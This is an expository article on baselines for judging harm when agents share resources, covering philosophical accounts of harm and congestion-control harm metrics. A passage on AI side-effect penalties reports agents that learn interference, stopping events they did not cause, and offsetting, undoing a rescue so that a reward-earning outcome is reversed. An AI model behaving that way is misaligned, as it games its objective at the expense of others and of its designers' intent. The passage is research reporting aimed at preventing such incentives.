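# Counterfactual baselines for judging when one agent's resource use harms others

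## Harm, shared resources and the need for a comparison

In moral philosophy, a baseline is the situation with which one compares a person's actual situation to decide whether somebody harmed them. Most accounts of harm need a baseline because they define harming a person as making them worse off, which implies a comparison. The choice of baseline rarely matters for an assault, but it matters a good deal when several people, firms or computer programs share a limited resource such as bandwidth or processor time. Each user's consumption may leave less for the others, yet few people would call all consumption harmful.

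Philosophers have discussed the question mostly in general work on harm and in a separate debate, running from John Locke to Robert Nozick, about taking unowned things without leaving others worse off. Network engineers faced it when they had to decide whether a new way of sending traffic damages the traffic already on a line. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, lists ethical and legal standards that depend on whether a particular act harmed a particular person. They include the Hippocratic oath, John Stuart Mill's principle that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, and the law of torts, which deals with compensation for injuries.

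### Worse off than what?

Petersen (2020), in *Harm and Criminalization*, argues that an account of harm must explain what a person's well-being consists in and what baseline a loss of well-being is measured against. The second question remains however one answers the first. Petersen suspects that philosophers have neglected it because the most obvious harms count as harms on almost any baseline. For example, the kicked dog in *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, a chapter on the ethics of harming, is worse off than it was before the kick and worse off than if the kicker had left it alone.

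These two comparisons can give different answers. In another case from the same chapter, a sick child needs a full dose of a medicine, but a careless pharmacist supplies only part of it. The child improves, though less than she would have on the full dose. She is better off than before, but the mistake still seems to have harmed her. Explaining why requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. Measuring the harm requires one too, because the size of the harm is the difference between how her illness went and how it would have gone on the full dose. The counterfactual comparative account defines harm by this comparison, so that an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off had it not occurred.

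Even that definition leaves open which alternative an act should be compared with, because there is often more than one way for an act not to occur. Alastair Norcross, whose view Eggleston describes and opposes, imagines that his father writes a will leaving him half the estate. He would have inherited everything if there had been no will, but as an undutiful son he deserved nothing. The will left him worse off than having no will, but better off than a will that cut him out. Norcross concludes that there is no basic fact of the form "this act harms this person", only facts of the form "this act is worse for them than that one", and that the alternative depends on the conversation people are having. Eggleston thinks that the ordinary definition survives, and that many acts harm people whatever anyone is talking about. Both accept that harm involves an alternative, but they disagree about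 whether anything apart from the speakers determines it.

Some philosophers hold that to harm a person is to put them in a bad state, such as pain or injury, regardless of how they would otherwise have fared. Rabenberg (2015) gives two counterexamples in *Harm*. A billionaire who loses a thousand dollars is harmed slightly, though she is not in a bad state by any measure. A doctor who moves a patient from far below an acceptable level of health to a little below it harms nobody, though the patient is still in a bad state. Both objections carry over to shared resources. A firm that drops from a thousand processors to five hundred can be harmed even if it still has plenty, and a village whose connection improves from terrible to poor has no complaint against whoever improved it.

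### Three users on one link

Two users, A and B, share an internet link that carries 90 megabits per second (Mbps), and each gets 45. A third user, C, joins and takes 60, which leaves A and B with 15 each.

Such a split can happen without sabotage, because the common rules for sending data over the internet tend to divide a full link equally between connections, not between users. Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) state in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* that each of *n* identical connections can expect one *n*th of the capacity. If A and B open one connection each and C opens four, each of the six connections runs at 15 Mbps, so C gets 60 Mbps in total.

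Whether C harmed A, and by how much, depends on what we compare A's 15 Mbps with. If C were absent, A would have 45 Mbps, so A has lost 30 Mbps, or two thirds. If the three divided the link equally, A would have 30 Mbps, so A has lost 15 Mbps, or half. Examining the link more closely won't settle which comparison is right. The claim "C's use harmed A" is incomplete without a baseline, just as "Anna is taller" is incomplete without someone to compare her with.

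These two calculations differ only in the size of the harm. Small changes to the example make it unclear whether there is any harm at all. Suppose yesterday the link carried only 60 Mbps, so A and B had 30 each. Overnight the operator raises the capacity to 90, and this morning C arrives and takes just 30. A and B still have 30 each, so they have lost nothing compared with yesterday, but they have a third less than the 45 each they would have had this morning without C.

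Immerman explains cases like this one in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, using the example of a patient who keeps getting worse, but more slowly because of a doctor's treatment. A before-and-after comparison makes the treatment look harmful because it combines the effects of the treatment and the disease. Immerman concludes that a good baseline holds outside factors constant. On the link, the outside factor is the operator's upgrade, which hides any loss caused by C's arrival. Unruh (2022), however, argues in *A Hybrid Account of Harm* that the before-and-after comparison survives the standard counterexamples and is more plausible than the counterfactual one.

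The second variant keeps the original story, with C taking 60, but adds a fourth user, D, who was waiting to join and would have taken the same 60 if C had stayed away. Removing C's use alone now changes nothing for A and B, who end up with 15 each either way. Philosophers call this preemption, one of the best-known difficulties for counterfactual accounts of harm.

### What runs out, and when

C's use can reduce the bandwidth available to A only because bandwidth is a rival resource, meaning that one user's consumption leaves less for others. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, give a kilogram of rice and an hour of an accountant's time as ordinary examples. Data is nonrival, since any number of firms can train their programs on the same million labelled images at once without using them up. If C's use of a data set harms A, the harm must come from something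 other than depletion.

Bandwidth and processor time also differ from rice, because they are finite but renew from one second to the next. Frischmann (2005), in *An Economic Theory*, groups computer networks with lakes and roads as "partially (non)rival" goods. Up to a point, an extra user takes nothing from the others. Beyond it, the others do lose something, and the loss grows with each newcomer, but the capacity returns when users leave. Benkler, reviewing Frischmann's later book, finds the label confusing because such resources are always rival and are merely not scarce over much of their range. The practical point holds under either description. If A and B each want only 15 Mbps, C can take 60 of the 90 Mbps and they lose nothing, because they would have used only 15 each without C. To know how much C harmed them, one has to know what they would have done with the capacity C took.

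When agents share a stock that runs down, the loss can come after the use that causes it. Suppose A, B and C share a prepaid account of 900 processor-hours for the month, and C uses 600 in the first week. A and B can keep working until they have used the remaining 300, so someone who checks after a week will find no loss. But if A and B would otherwise have used 450 hours each over the month and now get 150, they have each lost two thirds, the same fraction as on the link. With a stock, the comparison therefore needs a period as well as an alternative. On the link, the shortage ends when C logs off, although work that it delayed may remain behind schedule.

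### The candidate baselines

Five baselines recur in the literature and in practice. The temporal baseline is how A was doing before C began using the resource. The absence baseline is how A would do if C were not there. The default-action baseline is how A would do if C were there but took some default action instead of using the resource. The default may be doing nothing, but which action it should be is disputed, as is whether a mere failure to help can count as harm under this baseline. The fair-share baseline is how A would do if a stated fair rule, such as equal division, governed the resource. The entitlement baseline is how A would do if everyone gave A what they owe, such as the 20 Mbps that a contract promises.

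The fraction that A loses in each version of the story is as follows.

| Baseline | C takes 60 of 90 | Link grows from 60 to 90, C takes 30 | D would have taken the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | two thirds | none | two thirds |
| Absence, or a default of sending nothing | two thirds | one third | none |
| Fair share (30 each) | half | none | half |
| Entitlement (contract for 20) | a quarter | none | a quarter |

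Some of these entries are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. If the contract guaranteed only 10 Mbps, the bottom row would show no loss. If C's default action were to open one connection instead of four, A would have had 30 Mbps in the first story, and its loss would be half rather than two thirds.

### What to ask of a baseline

A baseline should give definite verdicts. Eggleston objects to Norcross partly on this ground. If the conversation determines which alternative an act is compared with, a person could truthfully say that they were right yesterday to call an act harmful, and also that the act was not harmful. A rule that sounds exact can also be vague. "Equal shares" gives A 30 Mbps if the shares go to users, but only 15 if they go to connections, in which case C, with four of the six connections, has taken exactly its share.

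Harm is hard to measure because, as Spang and colleagues note, any experiment shows only one set of outcomes and the experimenter has to infer the rest. In a laboratory, one can come close to seeing both outcomes by running the link twice. *Fair-Aurora* (2026), a comparison of sending programs that learn by trial and error, measures the speed of an ordinary data flow alone on a link, then its speed beside one of the programs, and counts the fraction of speed lost as harm. One program slowed the ordinary flow to 12 per cent below its solo speed, and another slowed it to 33 per cent below.

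Comparisons are harder to make on live networks. Spang and colleagues tested a cap on Netflix's video quality by applying it to part of the traffic. The cap relieved congestion, but it looked useless or worse because the capped streams ran 5 per cent slower than the uncapped ones. The uncapped streams were on the same links and had taken up the capacity that the capped ones freed. A comparison group that shares the resource is affected by the use under test, so its speed does not show what anyone would have had without that use.

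The third requirement is that the baseline should not presuppose the moral answer. People usually want to cite harm as a reason for thinking an act wrong, and that reason is empty if "harm" already means "loss through wrongdoing". Rabenberg accepts a condition of this kind, which he takes from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Immerman supports it with the case of a parent who throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack a toddler. The parent acts as a parent ought to, but still harms the dog. *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints* describes a student who loses the title of best in the class to a rival who does better work, and concludes that the rival harms him but does nothing wrong. Petersen argues against those who would have the state punish only wrongful harms that, once moral theory has picked out the wrongful ones, the notion of harm is redundant. This requirement is hardest for the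 entitlement baseline to meet. It is also the most open to dispute of the four, since Immerman himself allows that defining harm in moral terms need not be a fatal flaw, because not everyone who wants such a definition wants to derive morality from it.

Lastly, all users should be able to meet the baseline at once. Suppose A, B and C all want more than they can get, and each must leave the others no worse off than if he or she were absent. Then nobody may send anything, because any use by one leaves less for the others. Equal shares of 30 Mbps pass the test. C can get 60 by opening four connections, but only while the others don't do the same. If all three open four, the twelve connections run at 7.5 Mbps each and everyone gets 30 again. Spang and colleagues found the same effect in a laboratory test with ten applications. Applications with two connections got twice the speed of those with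 one, but when all ten had two, the advantage disappeared and more lost data had to be resent than before.

The temporal baseline works only while conditions hold steady. If the link drops from 90 to 60 Mbps, A and B cannot both keep their 45 Mbps, though neither has done anything to the other. Entitlements depend on who granted them. A provider that promises 45 Mbps to each of three customers on a 90 Mbps link has promised 135 Mbps in all, so if all three want their full speed at once, at least one will get less than promised, however the others behave.

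## What would have happened instead

The absence baseline and the default-action baseline both apply the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Hanna (2015) states this account precisely in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*. An event is harmful overall for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't happen than they are as a result of it. A possible world is a complete way things might have gone, and the closest is the one most similar to what actually happened. "Overall" means on balance. Life-saving surgery is bad for a patient in one respect, because it involves cutting them open, but good for them overall.

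The account's main attraction is that it separates an event from everything else going on at the time. Immerman, who ends up rejecting the usual version, describes pushing a pedestrian out of the path of a distracted driver. The pedestrian falls and skins a knee. The push caused the injury and left the pedestrian worse off than a moment earlier, but it did them good because the car would otherwise have hit them. The account also covers accidents. As Hanna notes, following Bradley, a boulder harms the person it lands on just as much whether it fell or somebody pushed it.

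### What takes the place of the use

The definition removes C's use, but we also have to specify what would have happened instead. Suppose C uses its 60 Mbps to send a large backup one afternoon over four connections. A loses 30 Mbps compared with C sending nothing, and 15 Mbps compared with C sending a smaller backup over one connection. C might also have waited until the evening, which would have given A 45 Mbps in the afternoon and 15 in the evening. Compared with that, sending the backup in the afternoon harms A a great deal if A goes home at six, and not at all if A needs the link equally at both times. Or C might have given up the line altogether. If C's subscription paid for a third of the capacity, A and B would then have shared 60 Mbps and had 30 each. By that comparison A loses only 15 Mbps, even though C sends nothing, just as in the first comparison.

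In all four alternatives, the afternoon backup doesn't happen. In principle, the account determines which alternative to use, because one is presumably closest to what actually happened. But which one is closest depends on facts about C that A may have no way of knowing, such as how urgent the backup was and whether C usually runs it at night.

Counterfactual baselines can also produce strange results. Hanna discusses a case of Norcross's in which an angry man called Knight chokes a philosopher called Phil. Knight would have dismembered Phil if he hadn't applied what he learned in anger management, so on the plain counterfactual account, the choking was good for Phil. Similarly, suppose C was about to open ten connections on the link but opened only four. With ten, every connection would have run at 7.5 Mbps, so C's four connections left A 7.5 Mbps better off. On this account, C's actual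 use seems less harmful the more connections C would otherwise have opened.

Hanna repairs the definition by treating free acts differently from other events. We compare a free act with the closest world in which the agent doesn't freely perform an act of that type, and the type depends on the agent's fundamental intention. Knight's intention was to hurt Phil, and Phil would have been better off if Knight hadn't tried to hurt him at all. Hanna's approach works less well for the backup, because C wants to copy some files, not to hurt anyone. If C didn't act on that intention, C might send nothing for an hour or use the link for something else.

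### The golf clubs Batman kept

Bradley's best-known objection to the account is the omission problem. In his example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him by keeping them. Bradley finds this implausible, because merely failing to benefit someone isn't harming them.

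Shared computing produces many such cases. Suppose a research group, C, has booked 100 processor-hours on a university cluster and finds on Wednesday that it won't need them. It plans to release them to another group, A, whose job is waiting, but then keeps them in case something comes up. A's job misses its deadline. The job would have been just as late if C had taken 100 hours from a common pool. If only A's shortfall matters, withholding is no different from taking, and anyone who leaves a processor idle harms everyone who could have used it.

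Hanna denies that the account goes this far. It covers events, and it isn't obvious that something not happening is an event. Even a decision not to give may be harmless. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Without that decision, he might have stayed undecided or never considered the idea, and Robin would still have no Batmobile. By the same reasoning, a group that briefly considers releasing its hours and decides against it hasn't necessarily harmed anyone.

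The golf clubs are different because Batman was going to hand them over. Hanna accepts the unwelcome verdict that Batman's change of mind harmed Robin, if only slightly. He argues that the Joker harmed Robin, and did so only by getting Batman to keep the clubs. Batman's change of mind had the same effect on Robin, so it harmed him too. Hanna defends the claim that preventing a benefit can be harmful with the case of a thief who steals medicine on its way to a patient, who then dies without it. He thinks we resist the verdict on Batman because we tend to call acts harmful when we think they are wrong, and Batman was free to keep his clubs. But an act can harm someone even when there is no strong reason against it.

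Justin Klocksiem tries to avoid the verdict in a reply that Hanna also examines. In his example, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. Klocksiem thinks it matters how close the better outcome was. If an intervention was needed to prevent that outcome, the intervention looks like harm, but if one was needed to bring it about, failing to intervene looks like a mere failure to benefit. Archie's intention to give the hat away was so weak that he would probably have kept it anyway. Hanna answers that this depends on why Archie changed his mind. If a fashion critic had mocked the hat and made Archie worry that Jughead would dislike it, Archie might well have given it to him without the critic's interference, and the account would again imply harm.

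On the cluster, one can at least check how close A was to the better outcome. If C's unused hours have always gone to the waiting list automatically, and C switches that setting off, then C intervened to stop A from getting them. If C has never released an hour, A was far from the better outcome. But this rule gives groups a reason not to start sharing, because a group that routinely shares can then do harm by stopping, while a group that hoards everything it books never harms anyone by hoarding.

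### Worse than nothing

Immerman proposes the worse-than-nothing account, on which you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them, whatever you would otherwise have done. He argues that a baseline should be neutral, because bad treatment looks like a favour when the alternative is dreadful, as with Knight, and giving less looks like harm when the alternative is generous. "Nothing" here means nothing to that person, during the time the act took. Immerman imagines someone who bops you on the shoulder and would otherwise have pulled your hair. If they had left you alone, they would have pestered the person next to you. On his account, the bop should be compared with the pestering.

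Under this rule, Knight harmed Phil, but Batman didn't harm Robin, because he did nothing to him. The rule has the drawback that neglect doesn't count as harm either, which Immerman accepts. He thinks that an adult who ignores the niece they are minding while she drowns does something terrible, but that drowning her would be worse, and that counting only the second as harm helps explain why.

"Doing nothing to A" is harder to define when A and C share a resource. Immerman observes that almost everything we do affects others a little, since even breathing leaves slightly less oxygen for anyone else in the room. He suggests that "nothing" could mean virtually nothing, or it could mean neither harming nor benefiting, and he doesn't choose. If it means virtually nothing, then, as with the absence baseline, every substantial transfer on a full link is harmful, even an equal share. If it means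 neither harming nor benefiting, the rule is circular, because we have to know which transfers are harmful before we can apply it.

It isn't always clear, either, whether a user has done something or failed to do something. Suppose the cluster holds C's hours until C clicks "release". If C never clicks it, C does nothing to A. Now suppose unused bookings expire every Thursday unless the holder renews them, and C renews. C has done something that leaves A worse off, so on Immerman's rule C has harmed A. C's motives and A's missed deadline are the same in both cases, and only the way the administrator set up the booking system differs. One could accept this, since the rules of a shared system settle who holds what. But then the verdict depends largely on those rules and not on a natural difference between acting and doing nothing.

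### Comparing with before

Unruh reaches the common verdict that Robin is not harmed without using a counterfactual. On her hybrid account, a person suffers harm if and only if they are badly off or worse off than they were before. Robin is neither badly off nor worse off than he was before Batman went shopping.

Unruh's defence of the before-and-after comparison depends on distinguishing being in a harmed state from being harmed by somebody. The usual counterexample is a declining patient whose doctor only slows the disease. Unruh replies that the patient does suffer harm, but that this doesn't imply the doctor harmed the patient, because the before-and-after account describes the patient's state and not who is responsible for it. She also uses the distinction against the counterfactual account, which implies that Tim suffers no harm if his nose would have been broken whatever anyone did,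 even though his nose is broken.

The clause about being badly off covers people who have never been better off, such as a patient born with a painful condition. It also allows some cases of prevented help to count as harm. If Ann stops an ambulance on its way to Bob, who is in pain, Bob is in a harmed state. He isn't if she stops him from buying what would have been a winning lottery ticket, though Unruh agrees that her behaviour seems objectionable.

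The lottery ticket resembles the case on the link in which C arrives just after the operator's upgrade, so A misses an improvement but loses nothing. That is a defensible description of A's situation, but it doesn't tell us how to judge C. Unruh doesn't offer it for that purpose, and suggests that the counterfactual account gets its plausibility from our intuitions about who harms whom. An operator could reasonably use the temporal baseline to notice that A's service has got worse, and to record by how much and for how long. To find out whether C is responsible, the operator still has to ask how A would have done without C's use.

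### Making the default an input

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures harm relative to a default action rather than looking for a single correct alternative. It treats every question about harm as incomplete until somebody supplies that default. In the paper's version of the golf club case, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of clubs. If the default is that she gives him nothing, her decision matches it and does no harm. If she is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands the clubs over, so keeping them harms him.

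The calculation also needs a causal model, meaning a set of equations that determine each person's outcome under every available action, and a utility function U that scores the outcomes. In the simplest case, let Y be the outcome a person gets after the actual action, and Y* the outcome the same person would have had under the default. Then

expected harm = the average over all persons of max(0, U(Y*) − U(Y)).

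Anyone who did better than they would have under the default adds zero to expected harm rather than a negative number, so one person's gain can't cancel another's loss. Expected benefit uses the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals average utility under the action minus average utility under the default.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 has the same survival rate, but it cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. If survival scores 1, death scores 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm of Treatment 1 is 0, because nobody who dies after it would have lived without it. Of every 100 patients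 who get Treatment 2, 20 die of the allergy. If the allergy is unrelated to how well people resist the disease, 10 of those 20 would have lived untreated, so the expected harm is 0.1.

Expected harm depends on the choice of default. If the default is Treatment 2, then on the same assumptions Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0.16, because 16 in every 100 patients would die after Treatment 1 but survive after Treatment 2.

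Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and leave that to whoever asks the question. They consider this a strength, since "Was the treatment effective?" also means little until we know what the treatment is being compared with. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern propose a rival definition that uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Like Richens and colleagues, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm for any pair of actions. It separates the harm rate, the share of people who would have done better under the other action, from the size of the loss. An action that is better on average can still have a high harm rate if its effects vary a lot between people.

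However, the choice of default can depend on what is owed. The clerk's default is to hand over the clubs because she owes them to Bob. Similarly, whether C's default should be to release its spare processor-hours depends on whether C ought to release them, which is probably what A and C disagree about. Once they have agreed on a default, they can use the formula to calculate how large the harm is, but the formula can't give them a reason to agree on that default.

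### What a trial cannot show

Even with an agreed default, no trial can establish that the expected harm of Treatment 2 is 0.1. Each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so a trial can show that 50 per cent of untreated patients and 80 per cent of treated ones survive, but not whether the treated patients who died would have died without it. The expected harm is 0 if all of them would have and 0.2 if none would have. The survival rates are compatible with any value in between, and a larger trial would not narrow the range.

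When nobody knows the causal model, Richens and colleagues suggest using the top of the range as a cautious estimate. They also note that a simulation lets us observe both outcomes directly. A computing cluster is closer to a simulation than a hospital is, because the operator can replay a recorded day with C's jobs removed. But the replay won't show which extra jobs A would have submitted if the processors had been free.

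Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show that comparisons of this kind can also go round in a circle. They imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet become active:

- Without treatment, one sixth of the patients die within a year and the rest stay as they are.
- Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the other half with a highly drug-resistant infection.
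- Weak antibiotics cure one sixth, without side effects, and leave the rest with a less resistant infection.

The strong antibiotics leave at least half of the patients better off than no treatment would, and the weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than the strong ones would. A doctor who started with no treatment and followed the first two trials in turn would therefore end up giving the weak antibiotics, even though they leave at least two thirds of the patients worse off than no treatment would.

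Sawant and Stensrud conclude that one should compare average outcomes instead. If one scores the six possible outcomes from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. Their example is a strong objection to counting harmed patients without considering how much each one loses, but a weaker objection to counterfactual harm in general. The circle also depends on changing the baseline between trials, so a doctor who compared every option with no treatment would avoid it. A network operator runs the same risk by judging each change to a link only against the previous arrangement. Each change could benefit most users, yet the whole series could leave most of them worse off than at the start.

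The gap between outcomes and counterfactuals also limits what an observer can learn about an AI system. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider a system that acts on an internal causal model of its environment. They assume that the model correctly predicts the results of each decision, and that an observer can see the decisions and their results. They define the system's perceived harm as the harm a decision does, according to the model, relative to a default. The observed behaviour narrows perceived harm to a range but generally doesn't determine it, because many models fit the same behaviour. Fairness is even harder to infer, because any behaviour is compatible with a model on which the system's decisions are perfectly fair. So if a scheduling system gives C most of the processors, an observer may not be able to tell from its record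 alone how much harm to A its model implied.

### Baselines for avoiding side effects

Researchers faced a similar choice when they tried to stop AI agents trained by reward from causing needless damage. An agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly may knock over a vase on the way, because nothing in the reward discourages it. One remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the world moves further from a baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three such baselines in small simulated worlds.

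The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, so it works like the temporal baseline. In one of the simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, and the agent gets a penalty for a change it didn't cause. It therefore learns to take the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. On a cluster, an agent with this penalty would have a reason to stop other users from filling the processors that were idle when it arrived.

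The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalized when the sushi is eaten and does not interfere. But in another simulated world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent keeps being penalized while the vase is intact. It learns to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. An agent rewarded for speeding up A's transfer could have a similar incentive to slow it down afterwards, since the transfer would have been slow without the agent.

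The stepwise inaction baseline replaces only the agent's latest action with doing nothing. The agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it. Delayed damage could still escape the penalty. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the broken vase is part of the baseline by then. Krakovna and colleagues address this by projecting the actual and baseline states forward with the agent idle and comparing the projections. With a suitable measure of deviation, this avoided both interference and offsetting in their tests, though they warn there may be other bad incentives they haven't considered.

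They recommend measuring deviation by relative reachability, the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world. Unlike a simple test of whether the agent can restore the baseline, this distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking a hundred. But it doesn't measure what other people lose. An agent that took A's processors but could hand them back at any moment might incur only a small penalty, because few states would have become harder for it to reach.

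Later work has refined the penalty more than the baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a related measure, which tracks changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. It adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent is running and guarantees limits on how often violations occur. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have studied the side effects of agents built on language models mostly in evaluation rather than in training. In one such evaluation, a language model imitates the agent's tools, so risky actions show up without doing damage.

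*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that inaction is still the usual baseline. It also describes an alternative, proposed by Kosoy, for agents that can pass any decision to a human. The baseline is then how well the agent would be expected to do if it passed every decision to the human.

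## Measuring the harm one user does on a shared network or processor

Network engineers have to choose a baseline whenever someone proposes a new way of sending data, because a program that speeds up its own traffic may slow down everyone else's. They began with a version of the absence baseline, and some have since combined it with a fair-share baseline.

### Why engineers wanted a test

On most internet links, each sender sets its own speed using a congestion control algorithm, rather than being assigned a share of the capacity. Data that arrives faster than the link can carry it waits in a queue, and once the queue is full, the equipment discards new arrivals. Reno, an early algorithm, and Cubic, the default on Linux computers, increase the sender's speed until data is lost, then reduce it. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, instead estimates the link's capacity and adjusts the sender's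 speed to keep the queue short. A sender that slows down less readily than others on the link tends to get more of the capacity.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, doesn't control which congestion control algorithms people use. As Duke and Fairhurst note in the IETF's 2025 guidelines, *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, Cubic and BBR both came into wide use without prior IETF review. In *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*, Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) therefore looked for a threshold engineers could use to judge whether a new algorithm was acceptable.

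Ware and colleagues rejected two older tests. One required a new algorithm to imitate Reno, for example by sending no faster than Reno would at the same rate of data loss. But Reno can't make full use of fast links, which was a main reason for replacing it. The other test required a new algorithm to share a link equally with the existing one. They thought this unrealistic, because Cubic doesn't always share equally even with itself. Equal division also makes little sense for delay, which every user wants to be as short as possible.

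### Harm as a lost fraction

Their alternative compares a flow, meaning the stream of data on one connection, with the same flow running alone. Let x be its performance alone and y its performance once a competitor has joined. For speed and other measures where more is better,

harm = (x − y) / x.

For delay and other measures where less is better,

harm = (y − x) / y.

In their example, Alice is on a video call that runs at 15 Mbps with a delay of 40 milliseconds. Her roommate Charlie starts a large file transfer, and her call drops to 10 Mbps with a delay of 50 milliseconds. The transfer causes a speed harm of 5/15, or 0.33, and a delay harm of 10/50, or 0.2. Dividing by the larger delay keeps the result between 0 and 1. Dividing by the original delay instead would make Alice's delay harm 0.25, and a delay that grew tenfold would score 9.

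This is the absence baseline in numerical form, and it accounts for what the affected user would have done with the capacity. A flow that only uses a tenth of a link suffers no speed harm when a newcomer takes the other nine tenths. Similarly, if an old algorithm would have been just as slow alone, its slowness doesn't count as harm caused by a new one.

The usual measure of equal sharing, Jain's fairness index, works differently. For N flows with speeds x₁ to x_N, it is

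(x₁ + … + x_N)² / (N × (x₁² + … + x_N²)).

Jain's fairness index gives equal speeds a score of 1. If two flows share a 100 Mbps link and one gets 90 Mbps while the other gets 10, the index is 100² / (2 × (90² + 10²)), or 0.61, whichever flow gets the 90. Ware and colleagues think that which flow gets the larger share matters a great deal when deciding whether to deploy a new congestion control algorithm. Suppose one flow uses the new algorithm, the other uses an old one, and each could fill the link alone. The flow using the old algorithm suffers a harm of 0.1 when it gets 90 Mbps and 0.9 when it gets 10. In the first case, only the person who chose the new algorithm has a complaint.

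By design, the measure protects whatever is already in use but not newcomers. That is reasonable for deciding whether to release an algorithm, but it would be harder to justify between two people on a shared link, where arriving first may not entitle anyone to more of the capacity.

### How much harm to allow

A limit of zero harm would keep every new algorithm off a full link, so Ware and colleagues propose letting a new algorithm harm an existing one's flows as much as those flows already harm each other. Two Cubic flows that split a link equally each lose half their solo speed, so a new algorithm would also be allowed to reduce a Cubic flow's speed by up to half. This limit is achievable because the existing algorithm already meets it.

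They don't let a designer justify a new algorithm's harm by citing the harm that one existing algorithm does to another. BBR can starve Cubic on some fast links, and if that counted as a precedent, every later algorithm would be allowed to do the same.

The rule still needs to specify which kinds of traffic to compare, because a large download and a web page affect other traffic on the network differently. Ware and colleagues consider three versions of the rule.

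*Worst-case bounded harm* allows the new algorithm to do as much harm as the old one does under its most harmful traffic pattern. Suppose the old algorithm shares almost perfectly but starves every other flow under one very rare pattern. A new algorithm could then starve other flows all the time and still pass. Ware and colleagues reject this version as too loose.

Under *equivalent bounded harm*, a new algorithm that will carry short transfers may do no more harm than the old one does when carrying short transfers. The paper's example of why this is too strict is an imagined algorithm that gives large transfers 75 per cent of a link and short ones 25 per cent. A short transfer then takes only a quarter of the link from a large one, so a new algorithm for short transfers could never take more than that. Even an equal split would fail the test, so the test would preserve the old algorithm's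 bias against short transfers.

*Symmetric bounded harm* sets the limit at the harm the old short transfer does to the large one or the harm the large one does to it, whichever is greater. In the example, this raises the limit from 25 to 75 per cent. Ware and colleagues prefer this version and compare it to the golden rule, but they say it needs further work.

One problem is that this version allows a bias to be completely reversed, so that the large transfer's share of the link falls from three quarters to one quarter. The person who loses may never have gained from the old bias, or even known which algorithm their computer was using. Another problem is that none of the three versions limits the harm a new algorithm does to other traffic using the same algorithm. An algorithm could pass by doing little harm to older traffic, even if it did a lot to its own. Once it had spread, its successor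 could harm it just as much, since the limit would then be the harm it did to itself. Users might end up much worse off than before the first change, even though each change satisfied the rule.

### Testing the measure

Measuring harm takes more experiments than measuring fairness, because it requires observing the affected flow in two situations. In *Is It Really Necessary to Go Beyond A Fairness Metric*, Islam, Hiorth and colleagues (2022) tested whether the extra work was worthwhile. On a laboratory network, they ran pairs of algorithms against each other for five minutes at a time, with link speeds from 10 to 100 Mbps and a range of delays and queue sizes. They compared an established algorithm's performance against a newcomer with its performance against another copy of itself.

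When Cubic competed with Reno, harm to speed followed much the same pattern as ordinary unfairness, so measuring it added little. Measuring harm to delay was more informative, because Cubic affected Reno's delay more than its speed. Harm also showed which algorithm hurt the other. Cubic did moderate harm to Reno, and the second version of BBR did considerable harm to Cubic. Reno harmed Vegas, an algorithm that slows down when delays grow, rather than the other way around.

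Islam and colleagues also used history as a standard. Cubic had replaced Reno as the internet's main algorithm without causing a collapse, so they reasoned that BBR should be safe too if it did no more harm to Cubic than Cubic had done to Reno. BBR failed this test on the fast, long-distance links where Cubic is most aggressive. It did at least 1.6 times as much harm to Cubic as Cubic did to Reno in half of the cases, and at least twice as much in 38 per cent of them. They concluded that harm was the more useful measure for judging whether a new algorithm is safe to deploy. But their standard assumes that the harm Cubic did to Reno is about the most that should be accepted from a new algorithm, and a network could avoid collapse while many of its users got poor service.

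### Subtracting the harm one should expect

The 2019 measure is hard to compare across links with different numbers of users. If a fourth flow joins three and all four share the link equally, the first three each lose 25 per cent of their speed. If a third flow joins two, the first two each lose 33 per cent, although the new flow again takes no more than an equal share.

Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, therefore call the original measure absolute harm and subtract the harm that one would expect from equal sharing. If N_old flows are on the link and N_new flows join them,

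relative harm = (speed without the newcomers − speed with them) / speed without the newcomers − (1 − N_old / (N_old + N_new)).

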